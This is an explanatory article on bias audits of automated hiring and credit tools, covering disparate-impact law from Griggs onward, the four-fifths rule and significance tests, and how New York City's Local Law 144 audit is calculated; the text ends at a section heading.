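# Bias audits of AI systems in hiring and credit: pass marks, test design and what audits miss

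## What a bias audit is and the legal ideas behind it

A bias audit checks whether an automated system treats groups of people differently or affects them differently. Employers use such systems to screen job applicants, and lenders use them to decide who gets credit and at what price. Most audits compare outcomes by sex and race and check the result against a numerical threshold. The practice is most developed in the United States, where it grew out of employment discrimination law that is decades older than the software. Much of its vocabulary still comes from that law.

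Suppose a woman applies for a job as a warehouse supervisor. Software scores her résumé 61 out of 100 and forwards only applicants with 65 or more to the recruiter, so no person sees her application. An auditor cannot tell from that one score whether anything is wrong. The auditor would want the records of everyone who applied, to calculate what share of women, of men and of each racial group the tool advanced. A more thorough auditor would also check whether people who score 65 or more do the job better than people who score lower, and might resubmit the same résumé under a man's name to see whether the score changes.

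In a credit example, a man applies for a $5,000 personal loan. A model puts his chance of default at 9%, and the lender turns him down because its limit is 8%. An auditor would compare approval rates between groups and check whether any of the model's inputs, such as postal code, stand in for race. Because the lender's aim of predicting repayment is measurable, the auditor could also check whether a different model would predict repayment about as well while turning down fewer people from the group with the lower approval rate. Outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally do not know their applicants' race, so the auditor has to estimate it.

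### Selection rates and impact ratios

The basic arithmetic is simple. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom a tool or employer advances. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), a study of the hiring audits that New York City requires, give the example of a job with 100 male and 100 female applicants, where 50 of the men and 40 of the women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is

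0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

The men have a ratio of 1 because they are the most selected group. Lenders call the same figure the adverse impact ratio, but they usually divide by the rate of a fixed reference group, such as white applicants, so their ratio can rise above 1.

The ratio for women in this example is exactly 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Under this rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, which means a substantially lower selection rate for one group, regardless of intent. If one fewer woman had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.78.

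The ratio doesn't measure the absolute size of the gap or whether the people who advanced deserved to. If 5 of 100 men and 4 of 100 women advance, the ratio is again 0.8, although the gap is now one person instead of ten. A tool that picked 50 men and 40 women at random would have the same ratio as a tool that picked the best 50 men and the best 40 women.

A tool can also penalise women and still produce a high impact ratio. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, but the women are stronger, so a fair reading of the résumés would advance 60 women and 50 men. If the tool marks women down and advances only 45 of them, its impact ratio is 45 ÷ 50, or 0.9, even though 15 women have lost their chance at an interview. Conversely, a low ratio can reflect a real difference in experience between the two groups of applicants. The ratio measures a result but doesn't show its cause, and American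 law has separate theories for the result and the cause.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The main federal law on job discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Its central section, *§ 2000e–2* of the U.S. Code, makes it unlawful to refuse to hire a person "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". Treating people differently because of a protected trait is called disparate treatment. A résumé screener that took points off for a woman's name would be a clear example.

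The next clause of the same section covers an employer who limits or classifies applicants in a way that would "tend to deprive any individual of employment opportunities" because of one of those traits. Courts have read that language, which focuses on consequences, as the basis for a second theory, disparate impact. Under this theory, a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended harm. For example, a screening tool that doesn't use applicants' sex but favors unbroken employment might be unlawful if it rejected many more women than men and unbroken employment had no bearing on the job.

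Auditors need different evidence for disparate impact and disparate treatment. An impact ratio is evidence about effects. To detect disparate treatment inside a model, auditors generally have to examine its inputs, or change the protected trait while holding everything else constant.

### From Griggs to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

Disparate impact comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), a case about a power station in Draper, North Carolina, where 14 of the 95 employees were black. Until 1965 the company openly kept its black workers in the Labor Department, where the best job paid less than the worst job in the other four departments. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, Duke Power began requiring new employees who wanted to work outside Labor to have a high school diploma and satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests. Two months later it began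 to let existing employees without a diploma transfer to the better departments if they passed the Wonderlic Personnel Test, which purports to measure general intelligence, and a test of mechanical comprehension. The company set the passing scores near the national median for high school graduates, so the tests would have screened out about half of all graduates.

Thirteen of the black employees sued. The lower courts found no intention to discriminate in the new requirements, and the company was paying two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. The Supreme Court accepted that finding but still ruled against the company. It held that Congress had outlawed practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". If a requirement shut out black workers, the employer could keep it only by showing that it related to job performance. Duke Power had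 no such evidence. A vice president testified that the company had simply judged that the requirements would raise the general quality of the workforce. White employees who had joined before the diploma rule were still doing their jobs satisfactorily and winning promotions.

The statistics in *Griggs* are crude by the standards of a present-day audit. The Court cited North Carolina census figures showing that 34% of white men and 12% of black men had finished high school. It also cited a separate case in which 58% of white and 6% of black test-takers had passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. The impact ratios are about 0.35 and 0.10. Neither figure came from Duke Power's own applicants, although the lower-court judges had agreed that white workers did far better on the company's requirements. The gaps were so wide that nobody needed a threshold or an exact count, but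 when a ratio is closer to 0.8, the choice of data and method can decide the result.

Duke Power also argued that Title VII expressly permits any "professionally developed ability test". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, had already rejected this argument in its 1966 guidelines, which said that a test does not become acceptable merely because someone who claims expertise in testing prepared it. The Court agreed and pointed to the Senate debate over the clause. Senator Case of New Jersey had opposed an earlier draft because it would have protected any professionally designed test. "Discrimination could actually exist under the guise of compliance with the statute," Case warned. The same worry applies to a hiring tool that a vendor supplies with an audit attached. In 1971 the Court asked for what industrial psychologists call validation, meaning evidence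 that a selection procedure measures or predicts what the job requires. An impact ratio of any size does not provide that evidence.

Under *Griggs*, workers could challenge a test by showing a racial disparity, and employers could defend it by showing that it was job-related. *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) added that workers could still win against a job-related test by pointing to another that would serve the employer as well without the same racial effect. In 1989, *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* made these cases harder to bring. It concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery where most cannery-line workers were nonwhite and most other workers were white. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, is hostile to the doctrine but useful on its history. It describes two holdings in *Wards Cove*.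 First, workers had to identify the particular practice that caused the disparity, since a lopsided workforce was not enough. Second, the employer had to produce some evidence of a business justification, but workers always had the burden of persuading the court.

Congress reversed the second holding in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and kept the first. A disparate-impact case under Title VII has since had three steps:

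1. The person complaining must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the person complaining can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists, one that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

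One exception to the first step could matter for automated hiring. If the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the Act allows a court to treat the whole process as one practice. Otherwise, an applicant who went through a résumé screener, a video interview and a recruiter's shortlist must show which of them caused the disparity.

The usual bias audit reports an impact ratio, which is evidence on only the first of these three steps. A tool with a ratio of 0.7 may still be lawful if it predicts job performance well and nothing better is available. Auditors can also find a ratio of 0.85 for a tool that has no connection to the job.

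The 1991 Act also forbids employers to adjust test scores, or to use different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex, so a vendor cannot raise a ratio of 0.7 by adding five points to every woman's score. Throwing out the results is risky too. New Haven discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam on which white firefighters had outscored the others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment because the city had no strong basis in evidence for thinking that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. An employer therefore has good reason to look for disparities, and for alternatives, before using the tool on real applicants.

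### The same steps in credit

Credit law adopted almost all of this framework. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop discrimination by sex and marital status, and in 1976 extended it to race, religion, national origin, age and some other grounds. The Act does not mention disparate impact. But according to the Senate report on the 1976 law, courts and agencies were to take *Griggs* and *Albemarle* as guides, especially on who has to prove what. The Federal Reserve Board relied on that history when it wrote an "effects test" into its credit rules, known as Regulation B, in 1977. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), reproduces the official commentary on the rule. Under that commentary, a neutral practice with a disproportionate effect could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate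 business need that the creditor could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means. This test has the same three steps, and the commentary explicitly applied it to the neutral factors in credit scoring systems.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the effects test after almost fifty years, effective July 2026, as part of a wider federal retreat from disparate impact. Disparate impact still applies under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under a number of state laws. In employment, Title VII itself has not changed and private plaintiffs can still sue under it, as the human resources association SHRM reported in June 2026.

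### Who runs the audit, and with what access

People use "bias audit" for at least three activities, which differ in who does the work and how much of the system that person can see.

The most standardised kind of bias audit is a calculation required by law. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to obtain a bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor needs counts of applicants and outcomes by group, but does not have to examine the model. The quality of the audit depends on the records that the employer or vendor provides. Auditors who do this work have described difficulty getting the data, according to research reviewed by Gerchick and colleagues.

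A vendor may also commission an audit of its own product. Such an audit can go much deeper because the vendor can give the auditor access to its training data, code and engineers, but it can also be shallower because the vendor chooses the questions and often decides what to publish. Gerchick and colleagues list dangers that scholars have raised, including "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor selects the data or model version with the most flattering numbers. The name alludes to p-hacking, in which researchers rerun an analysis until a result appears. An auditor with privileged access can still do this, and the access may make it easier.

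In an outside test, researchers, journalists or regulators examine a system without the vendor's help and see only its inputs and outputs. In a matched-application test, for instance, they submit applications that are identical except for a signal of race or sex, such as a name, and compare the outcomes. They control the inputs, which an auditor working from historical records cannot do, so they can expose disparate treatment directly. Because the applicants are invented, however, the test can show that applications under one name do better than those under another, but not what share of an employer's actual female applicants the tool advanced last year.

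None of the three covers a whole hiring decision. A tool's output usually goes on to a recruiter or another tool, and some candidates enter the process through a personal contact and bypass the software. Gerchick and colleagues therefore conclude that an audit of one tool in isolation is incomplete. The New York law requires only the calculation and sets no mark that a tool must reach, but when it took effect, one news outlet wrote that companies would have to prove that their hiring software "is free from racial and gender bias".

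How much we learn when a system passes a bias audit depends heavily on what the audit could have found. A pass/fail audit computes fixed statistics and compares them with a fixed mark. A tool can pass because it is fair, or because the data were too few or too coarse to reveal a problem. A failure-finding test starts with a suspected bias and arranges the inputs so that the bias, if present, would probably show up. We learn more from a clean result on this kind of test, provided the testers suspected the right bias.

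## The four-fifths rule and other pass marks

The best-known pass mark in hiring audits is an impact ratio of 0.8, from the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The commission adopted the Guidelines jointly with three other federal agencies so that employers would face one federal standard on hiring tests. Under section 4D (29 CFR 1607.4(D)), the agencies compare the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group with that of the most selected group. They generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest one as "evidence of adverse impact", and generally don't treat a rate above that mark as such evidence.

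Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced the rule to California guidance from 1972 but found no official explanation for the number. According to an anecdotal account of the drafting, one camp wanted 70% and another wanted 90%, so they settled on 80%. In the same account, the drafters also wanted a statistical test, but they put a simple calculation first because they knew that the state's enforcement staff could not run statistical tests in the field. The EEOC had a similar problem in 1978, with an estimated caseload of up to 80,000 investigations a year.

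The agencies called the four-fifths rule a rule of thumb. In the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines, they wrote that it was "not intended as a legal definition" and was meant to keep investigators' attention on serious discrepancies. Under Section 4D of the Guidelines, a ratio above 0.8 can still amount to adverse impact if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. The section also says that a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive brought in an unusual pool of candidates.

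Two examples from the EEOC and its partner agencies show how they can depart from the four-fifths rule. In the first, a ban on applicants with an arrest record disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 0.94, well above four-fifths. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the figures are national and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. In the second, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 black applicants, a ratio of 0.75, which is below four-fifths. The agencies would not act on these figures alone, because hiring one more black applicant in place of a white one would have made the black selection rate higher than the white rate.

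Judges have also been cautious about the rule. The Supreme Court remarked in 1988 that the rule had "not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts". *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) reviewed the appeals court decisions and concluded that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

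### What an employer has to show after failing

The mark matters mainly because the Guidelines require an employer to validate a selection process that has adverse impact, or to justify it in some other way that federal law allows. If the process has no adverse impact, the Guidelines don't require the employer to show that it works.

The Guidelines recognise criterion-related, content and construct evidence. In a criterion-related study of a résumé screener for warehouse supervisors, the employer would collect a measure of job performance, such as error rates or managers' ratings, and check whether people with higher scores do better. Content evidence suits a test that reproduces part of the work. If supervisors spend much of the day planning shifts, a shift-planning exercise might qualify. For construct evidence, the employer identifies a characteristic important for success in the job,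 perhaps conscientiousness, and shows that the procedure measures it. Most machine-learning screeners would probably need a criterion-related study, since scoring a résumé does not reproduce a supervisor's work.

The evidence also has to fit the way the employer uses the score. Proof that people above a certain score can do the job may not justify ranking everyone by score if ranking has a greater adverse impact. As part of the study, the employer should look for alternatives that are about as valid and have less adverse impact. This is close to the third step of a disparate-impact lawsuit, except that here the employer looks for the alternatives.

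Criterion-related studies are difficult, partly because job performance is hard to measure. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, reviewed two decades of research on the problem. A performance measure can leave out important parts of the job or include irrelevant ones. Workers' relative performance also changes over time. In weekly data on sewing machine operators, one month's output predicted relative output better for the next month than for several months later. Applicants also try their hardest on a test, while managers rate ordinary working days. Cascio and Aguinis think this mismatch may partly explain why developers struggle to build selection procedures that account for more than 25% of the variation in performance scores.

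Training a model on a company's own staff does not solve the problem. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how the vendor pymetrics trained each of its screening models to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played online games from how random people in its database played them. A high score therefore means that an applicant plays like the current staff. Finding out whether high scorers do better work would require a separate study.

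Raghavan and Kim point out that employers have a strong incentive to stay above 0.8 and so avoid validation, which is complex and expensive. The EEOC plans to withdraw the Guidelines, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Withdrawal would remove the official method of validation but would not change employers' liability under Title VII.

### The z-test

An impact ratio of 0.75 could come from a comparison of 20 people, where one different decision might erase the gap between groups, or of 20,000, where chance is not a plausible explanation. Statisticians tell these cases apart with a significance test, which measures how easily chance alone could have produced the gap.

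A common version is the two-proportion z-test. Let p₁ and p₂ be the selection rates of the two groups, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate of both groups combined. Then

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The top of the fraction is the gap between the groups. The bottom, called the standard error, is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if everyone had the same probability of selection. If the probabilities are the same, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time, so a difference is usually called statistically significant when z is outside that range. A federal appeals court recommended this 5% level in *Palmer v. Shultz* (1987). Courts also accept related methods such as Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small numbers.

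A large z is evidence against chance as the explanation, but it does not show whether the cause is discrimination or a legitimate difference between the applicants. A small z does not show that the groups have equal chances, although people often read it that way. Cascio and Aguinis warn that samples are often too small to reveal a real difference.

### Where the marks disagree

Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 39 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.78, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule. The combined selection rate is 0.445 and the standard error is 0.070, which gives

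z = 0.11 ÷ 0.070 = 1.6.

Chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 12% of the time, so the tool passes at the 1.96 mark.

Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply, and a tool advances 50% of the men and 45% of the women. The ratio is 0.90, so the tool clearly passes the four-fifths rule. But the standard error has shrunk to 0.0071 and z is about 7, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap. At the men's rate, 500 more women would have advanced, whereas in the comparison of 100 men and 100 women, the tool failed the rule over a shortfall of 11.

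The rule is also weak when a tool advances nearly everyone. If it selects 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is 0.92, so the tool passes even though it rejects women five times as often as men. A group with a selection rate of 80% or more cannot fail the four-fifths rule, because no other group's rate can exceed 100%. Conversely, a very selective employer can fail over a tiny gap. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of black applicants, which fails, with one that hires 90% and 73%, which passes.

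*What Happened in Hazelwood* (Meier, Sacks and Zabell, 1984) cites several similar real cases from the 1970s and early 1980s. In *Cormier v. P.P.G. Industries*, the company hired 86 of 2,499 white and 24 of 1,050 black applicants for utility crew jobs in 1977. It would have hired 36 black applicants at the white rate. In *Jackson v. Nassau County*, 99 of 113 white and 40 of 55 black candidates passed an exam for community service assistants. In *Moore v. Southwestern Bell*, 453 of 469 white and 248 of 277 black clerks passed a promotion test. The table compares these cases with the invented examples, using 100 people in each group for the 98% and 90% rates.

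| Case | Selected, higher group | Selected, lower group | Impact ratio | z | Below 0.8? | Beyond 1.96? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, small | 50 of 100 | 39 of 100 | 0.78 | 1.6 | Yes | No |
| Invented, large | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 7.1 | No | Yes |
| Invented, lenient | 98 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0.92 | 2.4 | No | Yes |
| *Cormier* | 86 of 2,499 | 24 of 1,050 | 0.66 | 1.8 | Yes | No |
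| *Jackson* | 99 of 113 | 40 of 55 | 0.83 | 2.4 | No | Yes |
| *Moore* | 453 of 469 | 248 of 277 | 0.93 | 3.9 | No | Yes |

Both the trial court and the appeals court in *Moore* decided that the difference was not substantial, although black clerks failed the test three times as often. Yet in *Green*, a 1975 case, the court found adverse impact where an employer had rejected about 5% of black and 2% of white applicants for having criminal convictions. The impact ratio was 0.97, even closer to parity than in *Moore*.

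### How often a fair tool fails

With any pass mark, a fair tool can fail by chance and a biased tool can pass by chance. The federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule without formally analyzing how often either error occurs, according to a summary of Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*.

Both rates can be very high. Imagine a tool that gives every applicant the same 20% chance of selection, whatever their sex, and suppose that 50 men and 50 women apply. On average it selects ten of each, but the actual numbers vary. The spread of the ratio is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale, where its standard deviation is approximately

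√[0.8/(0.2 × 50) + 0.8/(0.2 × 50)] = 0.4.

The logarithm of 0.8 is −0.22, only a little more than half a standard deviation from zero. A perfectly fair tool would therefore fail about 58% of the time, with a ratio below 0.8 in one direction or the other. With 500 people in each group, it would fail about 8% of the time.

Greenberg (1979), in *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, pointed out large errors of both kinds within a year of the Guidelines. Boardman (1979), in *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, calculated the exact probabilities assuming the employer has a fixed number of places to fill, which changes the result somewhat. If the employer in the example must select exactly 20 of the 100 applicants and picks them at random, the chance of a ratio below 0.8 is about 45%.

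Roth and colleagues simulated a more realistic process, in which applicants had to pass one selection method and then another. They drew majority and minority applicants from identical populations, so any adverse impact was a false alarm. With 200 applicants, 12% of them from the minority, the four-fifths rule gave a false alarm between 10% and 35% of the time when the employer was fairly selective, because only a few of the 24 minority applicants could be hired. In a second simulation, the groups had realistic differences in average scores, and an employer that used a cognitive ability test and then a structured interview would break the rule about 75% of the time. Those failures reflect real differences in outcome rather than chance, but they don't show whether the test is valid for the job.

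Employers pay less attention to the opposite error, in which a biased tool passes by chance. Suppose each man has a 20% chance of selection and each woman has a 14% chance, a true ratio of 0.7. With 50 applicants in each group, the observed ratio will still be 0.8 or higher about 38% of the time.

The z-test has a much lower false alarm rate, about 5% by design, but it would catch the same biased tool only about one time in eight. If ten of the 50 men advance, z passes 1.96 only if three or fewer women do, which is a ratio of 0.3 or less. Larger samples reduce both false alarms and missed cases, and the number of applicants an auditor needs depends on the size of the bias.

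### From rule of thumb to software default

Many developers now encounter the four-fifths rule in a software package that leaves out its exceptions. An earlier version of *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces this to a 2015 computer science paper by Feldman and colleagues. Feldman's group defined a data set as having "disparate impact" when the rate of favorable outcomes for the minority is at most 0.8 times the rate for the majority.

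The new definition differs from the agencies' rule in three important ways. It makes a low ratio conclusive, whereas the agencies treated it as evidence. It covers any yes-or-no decision, not just employment. It also divides the minority's selection rate by the majority's rate instead of the highest rate, so it can't flag a tool that favors the minority. If a tool selects 40% of the majority and 60% of the minority, the new formula gives 1.5 and no warning, while the original rule gives the majority a ratio of 0.67, which is below four-fifths.

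Watkins and colleagues then looked at seven toolkits and commercial products for measuring fairness, six of which suggested an 80% threshold. The documentation for Audit-AI, an open-source toolkit from pymetrics, described 0.8 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", which it has never been. Another toolkit, Aequitas, treated any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, even for quantities such as the false positive rate, to which the Guidelines don't apply. The seventh, Microsoft's Fairlearn, suggests no threshold. One data scientist who looked for one there used the 80% from IBM's toolkit instead.

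By February 2022, people had downloaded the open-source toolkits more than 600,000 times. That number overstates the spread of the 0.8 mark, since Fairlearn accounted for more than half of the downloads. The survey covers what the documentation recommends, and we don't know how many companies have mistaken a ratio of 0.8 for legal protection. But the mistake would be easy to make with software that prints "pass" beside the number. Some of the products were for lenders, who have their own pass marks.

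### One mark or two

There is still a good case for a simple pass mark. An employer can apply the four-fifths rule by hand, using only the number of applicants and selections in each group. Bobko and Roth (2004), in *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact*, credit the rule with intuitive appeal and "arithmetic directness", though they also describe its many ambiguities. The rule is also predictable, because an employer can work out before using a tool what result would attract an investigator's attention.

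Ratios are easier to compare between employers than z-scores. If the number of applicants doubles and the selection rates stay the same, z rises by about 40%, even though the tool hasn't changed. An agency that ranked employers by z would largely be ranking them by size. For an office with tens of thousands of complaints and few statisticians, the ratio was a sensible way to decide where to look first. The agencies also preferred it because, according to the EEOC's answers, a significance test is unlikely to confirm even a large real difference when an employer selects few people.

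However, when the pass mark is predictable, developers can build models to meet it. Raghavan and Kim describe vendors who test a model for differences in selection rates, remove the inputs that contribute to them, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. This may be a sincere attempt to reduce bias, and sometimes it will succeed, but it can also leave a plaintiff without the statistics needed for the first step of a lawsuit. If a tool produces scores, the vendor or employer might instead choose a cutoff at which the selection rates are close, even if one group ranks well below another. The low ranking can still hurt that group later if recruiters work down the list.

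Some researchers and practitioners therefore fail a tool only if the gap is both practically significant, usually meaning a ratio below 0.8, and statistically significant, with z beyond 1.96. Bommasani and colleagues use this standard in their study of pymetrics, but with a stricter threshold for statistical significance because they test hundreds of positions. At 1.96, about one fair position in twenty would show a statistically significant gap by chance.

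In 1984, Meier and colleagues argued for two marks. They believed the Guidelines had always meant this, and they called the agencies' later answers "confusing to the point of incoherence". Their main concern was that hiring often violates the assumptions behind significance tests. The z-test treats each applicant's result as independent of the others. Suppose that 60 of 100 white and 40 of 100 black applicants pass a test, so that z is 2.8. If the applicants came in groups of four who had prepared together and passed or failed together, there would be only 25 independent results on each side, and z would be 1.4. Recruitment can also distort pass rates. The police department in Washington, D.C., once urged black residents to take its entrance test even if they doubted they would pass, and the black pass rate fell. Small distortions like these could make a large employer almost certain to fail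 a significance test. Requiring a ratio below 0.8 as well gives some margin for error.

For the fair tool with 50 applicants in each group, the combination cuts the false alarm rate from about 58% to about 5%. Roth and colleagues also found markedly fewer false alarms when they followed a failure of the four-fifths rule with a significance test.

The second mark still gives arbitrary results in borderline cases. In *Reynolds v. Sheet Metal Workers Local 102*, an apprenticeship program accepted 14 of 44 black applicants and 41 of 80 others, a ratio of 0.62. By the formula above, z is 2.1, so the program fails both marks. Meier and colleagues apply a standard correction for small counts, which lowers z to 1.9, so the program passes the second mark. The court had other evidence and found that the plaintiffs had made their initial case.

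Failing a tool only when it misses both marks reduces false alarms, but it also lets more biased tools pass. None of the six examples in the table would fail such an audit. At a small employer, almost any disparity would pass. The biased tool with a true ratio of 0.7 and 50 applicants in each group would pass about seven times in eight. At a large employer, a moderate disparity would pass however many people it affected. If 100,000 men and 100,000 women apply and a tool advances 50% of the men and 40.5% of the women, the ratio is 0.81, so the tool passes even though 9,500 fewer women than men go forward. A lenient first screen that rejects 2% of men and 10% of women would pass with any number of applicants.

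## How New York City's required hiring audit is calculated

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 5, 2023, requires yearly bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets the method and lists the figures an auditor must calculate and an employer must publish. The department modelled the calculation on the federal Guidelines but left out the four-fifths mark.

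### Which tools count

The law covers software that gives a score, ranking, recommendation or similar "simplified output" about job applicants or employees up for promotion. A computer must have chosen the inputs and their weights, at least in part. A checklist whose points a recruiter assigned by hand would not count, even if a program added them up. Programs that only transcribe or translate an interview don't count either.

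The output must also carry enough weight in the decision, which means that the employer relies on it alone, weights it more heavily than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose an employer ranks applicants for warehouse supervisor by a model's résumé score, a skills test and an interview. The tool needs an audit if the weights are 40%, 30% and 30%, but not if they are 30%, 35% and 35%, even though the résumé score will still decide many close cases. Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues (2024) note in *Bias audit laws* that many tools are meant to support human decisions, so employers can argue that the law doesn't cover them. This may be one reason so few employers have published an audit.

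The audit requirement covers tools that screen applicants early in the process, even if a person makes the final choice. Tools that search a résumé bank for people to invite are exempt because those people haven't applied yet, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The job must be at a New York office at least part of the time or, if it is fully remote, be associated with one. Employment agencies in the city are also covered. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advised companies in November 2026 to inventory these tools because the department was becoming more aggressive.

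The auditor cannot have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve or license auditors. A vendor may commission one audit for all its customers, but each employer is responsible for making sure a valid audit exists.

### Historical data, pooled data and test data

The auditor normally uses historical data, meaning records from the tool's use on applicants. These records can come from one employer or several. An employer can rely on other employers' records only if it has added its own to the pool or has never used the tool. The rule sets no minimum contribution, so an employer with 60 applicants could rely on an audit of 60,000, in which its own records would barely affect the result. The pooled employers can also be hiring for different types of jobs. Pooling can therefore hide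 a disparity at one employer or in one occupation.

If there isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, which the rule defines simply as any data that is not historical. The department's examples show how this works:

- An employer that is about to use a tool for the first time can rely on other employers' records or on test data.
- An employment agency has six months of records, too few for an audit. It can add them to a pool or use test data.
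- An employer has three years of records, enough for an audit. It can use them alone or add them to a pool, but it cannot use test data.

The department has not defined "statistically significant", so the auditor decides when the records are too few. It has also set no standards for test data, although the published summary must explain where the data came from. A careful auditor could recruit a panel of people, ask them their race and sex, and have the tool assess them. Hilliard and colleagues note that industrial psychologists often do this before an employer starts using a new test. But because there are no standards, an auditor can also make up the scores.

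The auditor also needs to know each applicant's race and sex, which many applicants don't give. The city does not let auditors fill the gaps by estimating race from names or addresses, as lenders do. Auditors leave applicants whose race or sex is unknown out of the calculation, and the summary reports only their number. For employers that collect no demographic data, the department again points to test data. An employer with years of records might qualify to use test data because it never asked applicants about their race or sex.

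### Calculating the ratios

For a tool that selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. With two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories, there are 14 combinations and 23 impact ratios in total.

The department illustrates the calculation with invented data from a résumé screener that several employers use. It selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, so the women's ratio is 0.98. Some of the combined groups have lower ratios:

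| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Asian men | 321 | 167 | 52.0% | 1.00 |
| Asian women | 295 | 135 | 45.8% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Asian applicants as a whole have a ratio of 0.95, which hides the difference between Asian men and Asian women. Tables that combine race and sex can therefore show disparities that separate tables for each do not.

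However, comparing 14 groups also produces more low ratios by chance. Each group's rate is divided by the highest of the 14 rates, which is usually high partly through luck when the groups are small. If a fair tool gave everyone a 50% chance of selection and each group had 50 applicants, the highest rate would typically be about 62% and the lowest about 38%, so the lowest ratio in the table would be around 0.61. With 1,000 applicants in each group, it would be around 0.90. The rule doesn't require a significance test or a margin of error, so readers have to judge from the group sizes how much chance might have contributed.

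Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the résumé example, Native American women are 0.7% of the applicants, and theirs is the only ratio below 0.8. An auditor could reasonably leave it out, because one more selection would have raised it from 0.79 to 0.90. The summary must still give the number of applicants and the selection rate for an excluded group, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio.

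A 2% cutoff is a poor way to identify groups that are too small for a reliable ratio. In an audit of 168 people, the auditor must calculate a ratio for a group of four, because it is above 2%. In a pooled audit of 100,000, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is large enough to show a five-point gap in selection rates clearly.

Many tools give each applicant a score and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median. The impact ratio then compares scoring rates instead of selection rates.

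### Publishing without a pass mark

The department's example of a scoring tool rates applicants for "culture fit". Of the 16 Hispanic men, 12 score above the median, compared with 3 of the 12 Asian women, so the Asian women's ratio is 0.33. White applicants as a whole have a ratio of 0.58. The department presents these results as a completed audit, without comment. It tells employers that the law "does not require any specific actions" after an audit, whatever the result.

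The employer must publish a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website, or link to one there, before using the tool. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people of unknown race or sex, and, for each group, the number of applicants, the rate and the ratio. The employer must also publish the date it began using the tool and keep all of this online for at least six months after the last use.

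An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.33 has complied with Local Law 144 but may still be breaking federal, state or city discrimination law. A rejected applicant could use the published ratio as evidence.

### Why the median can mislead

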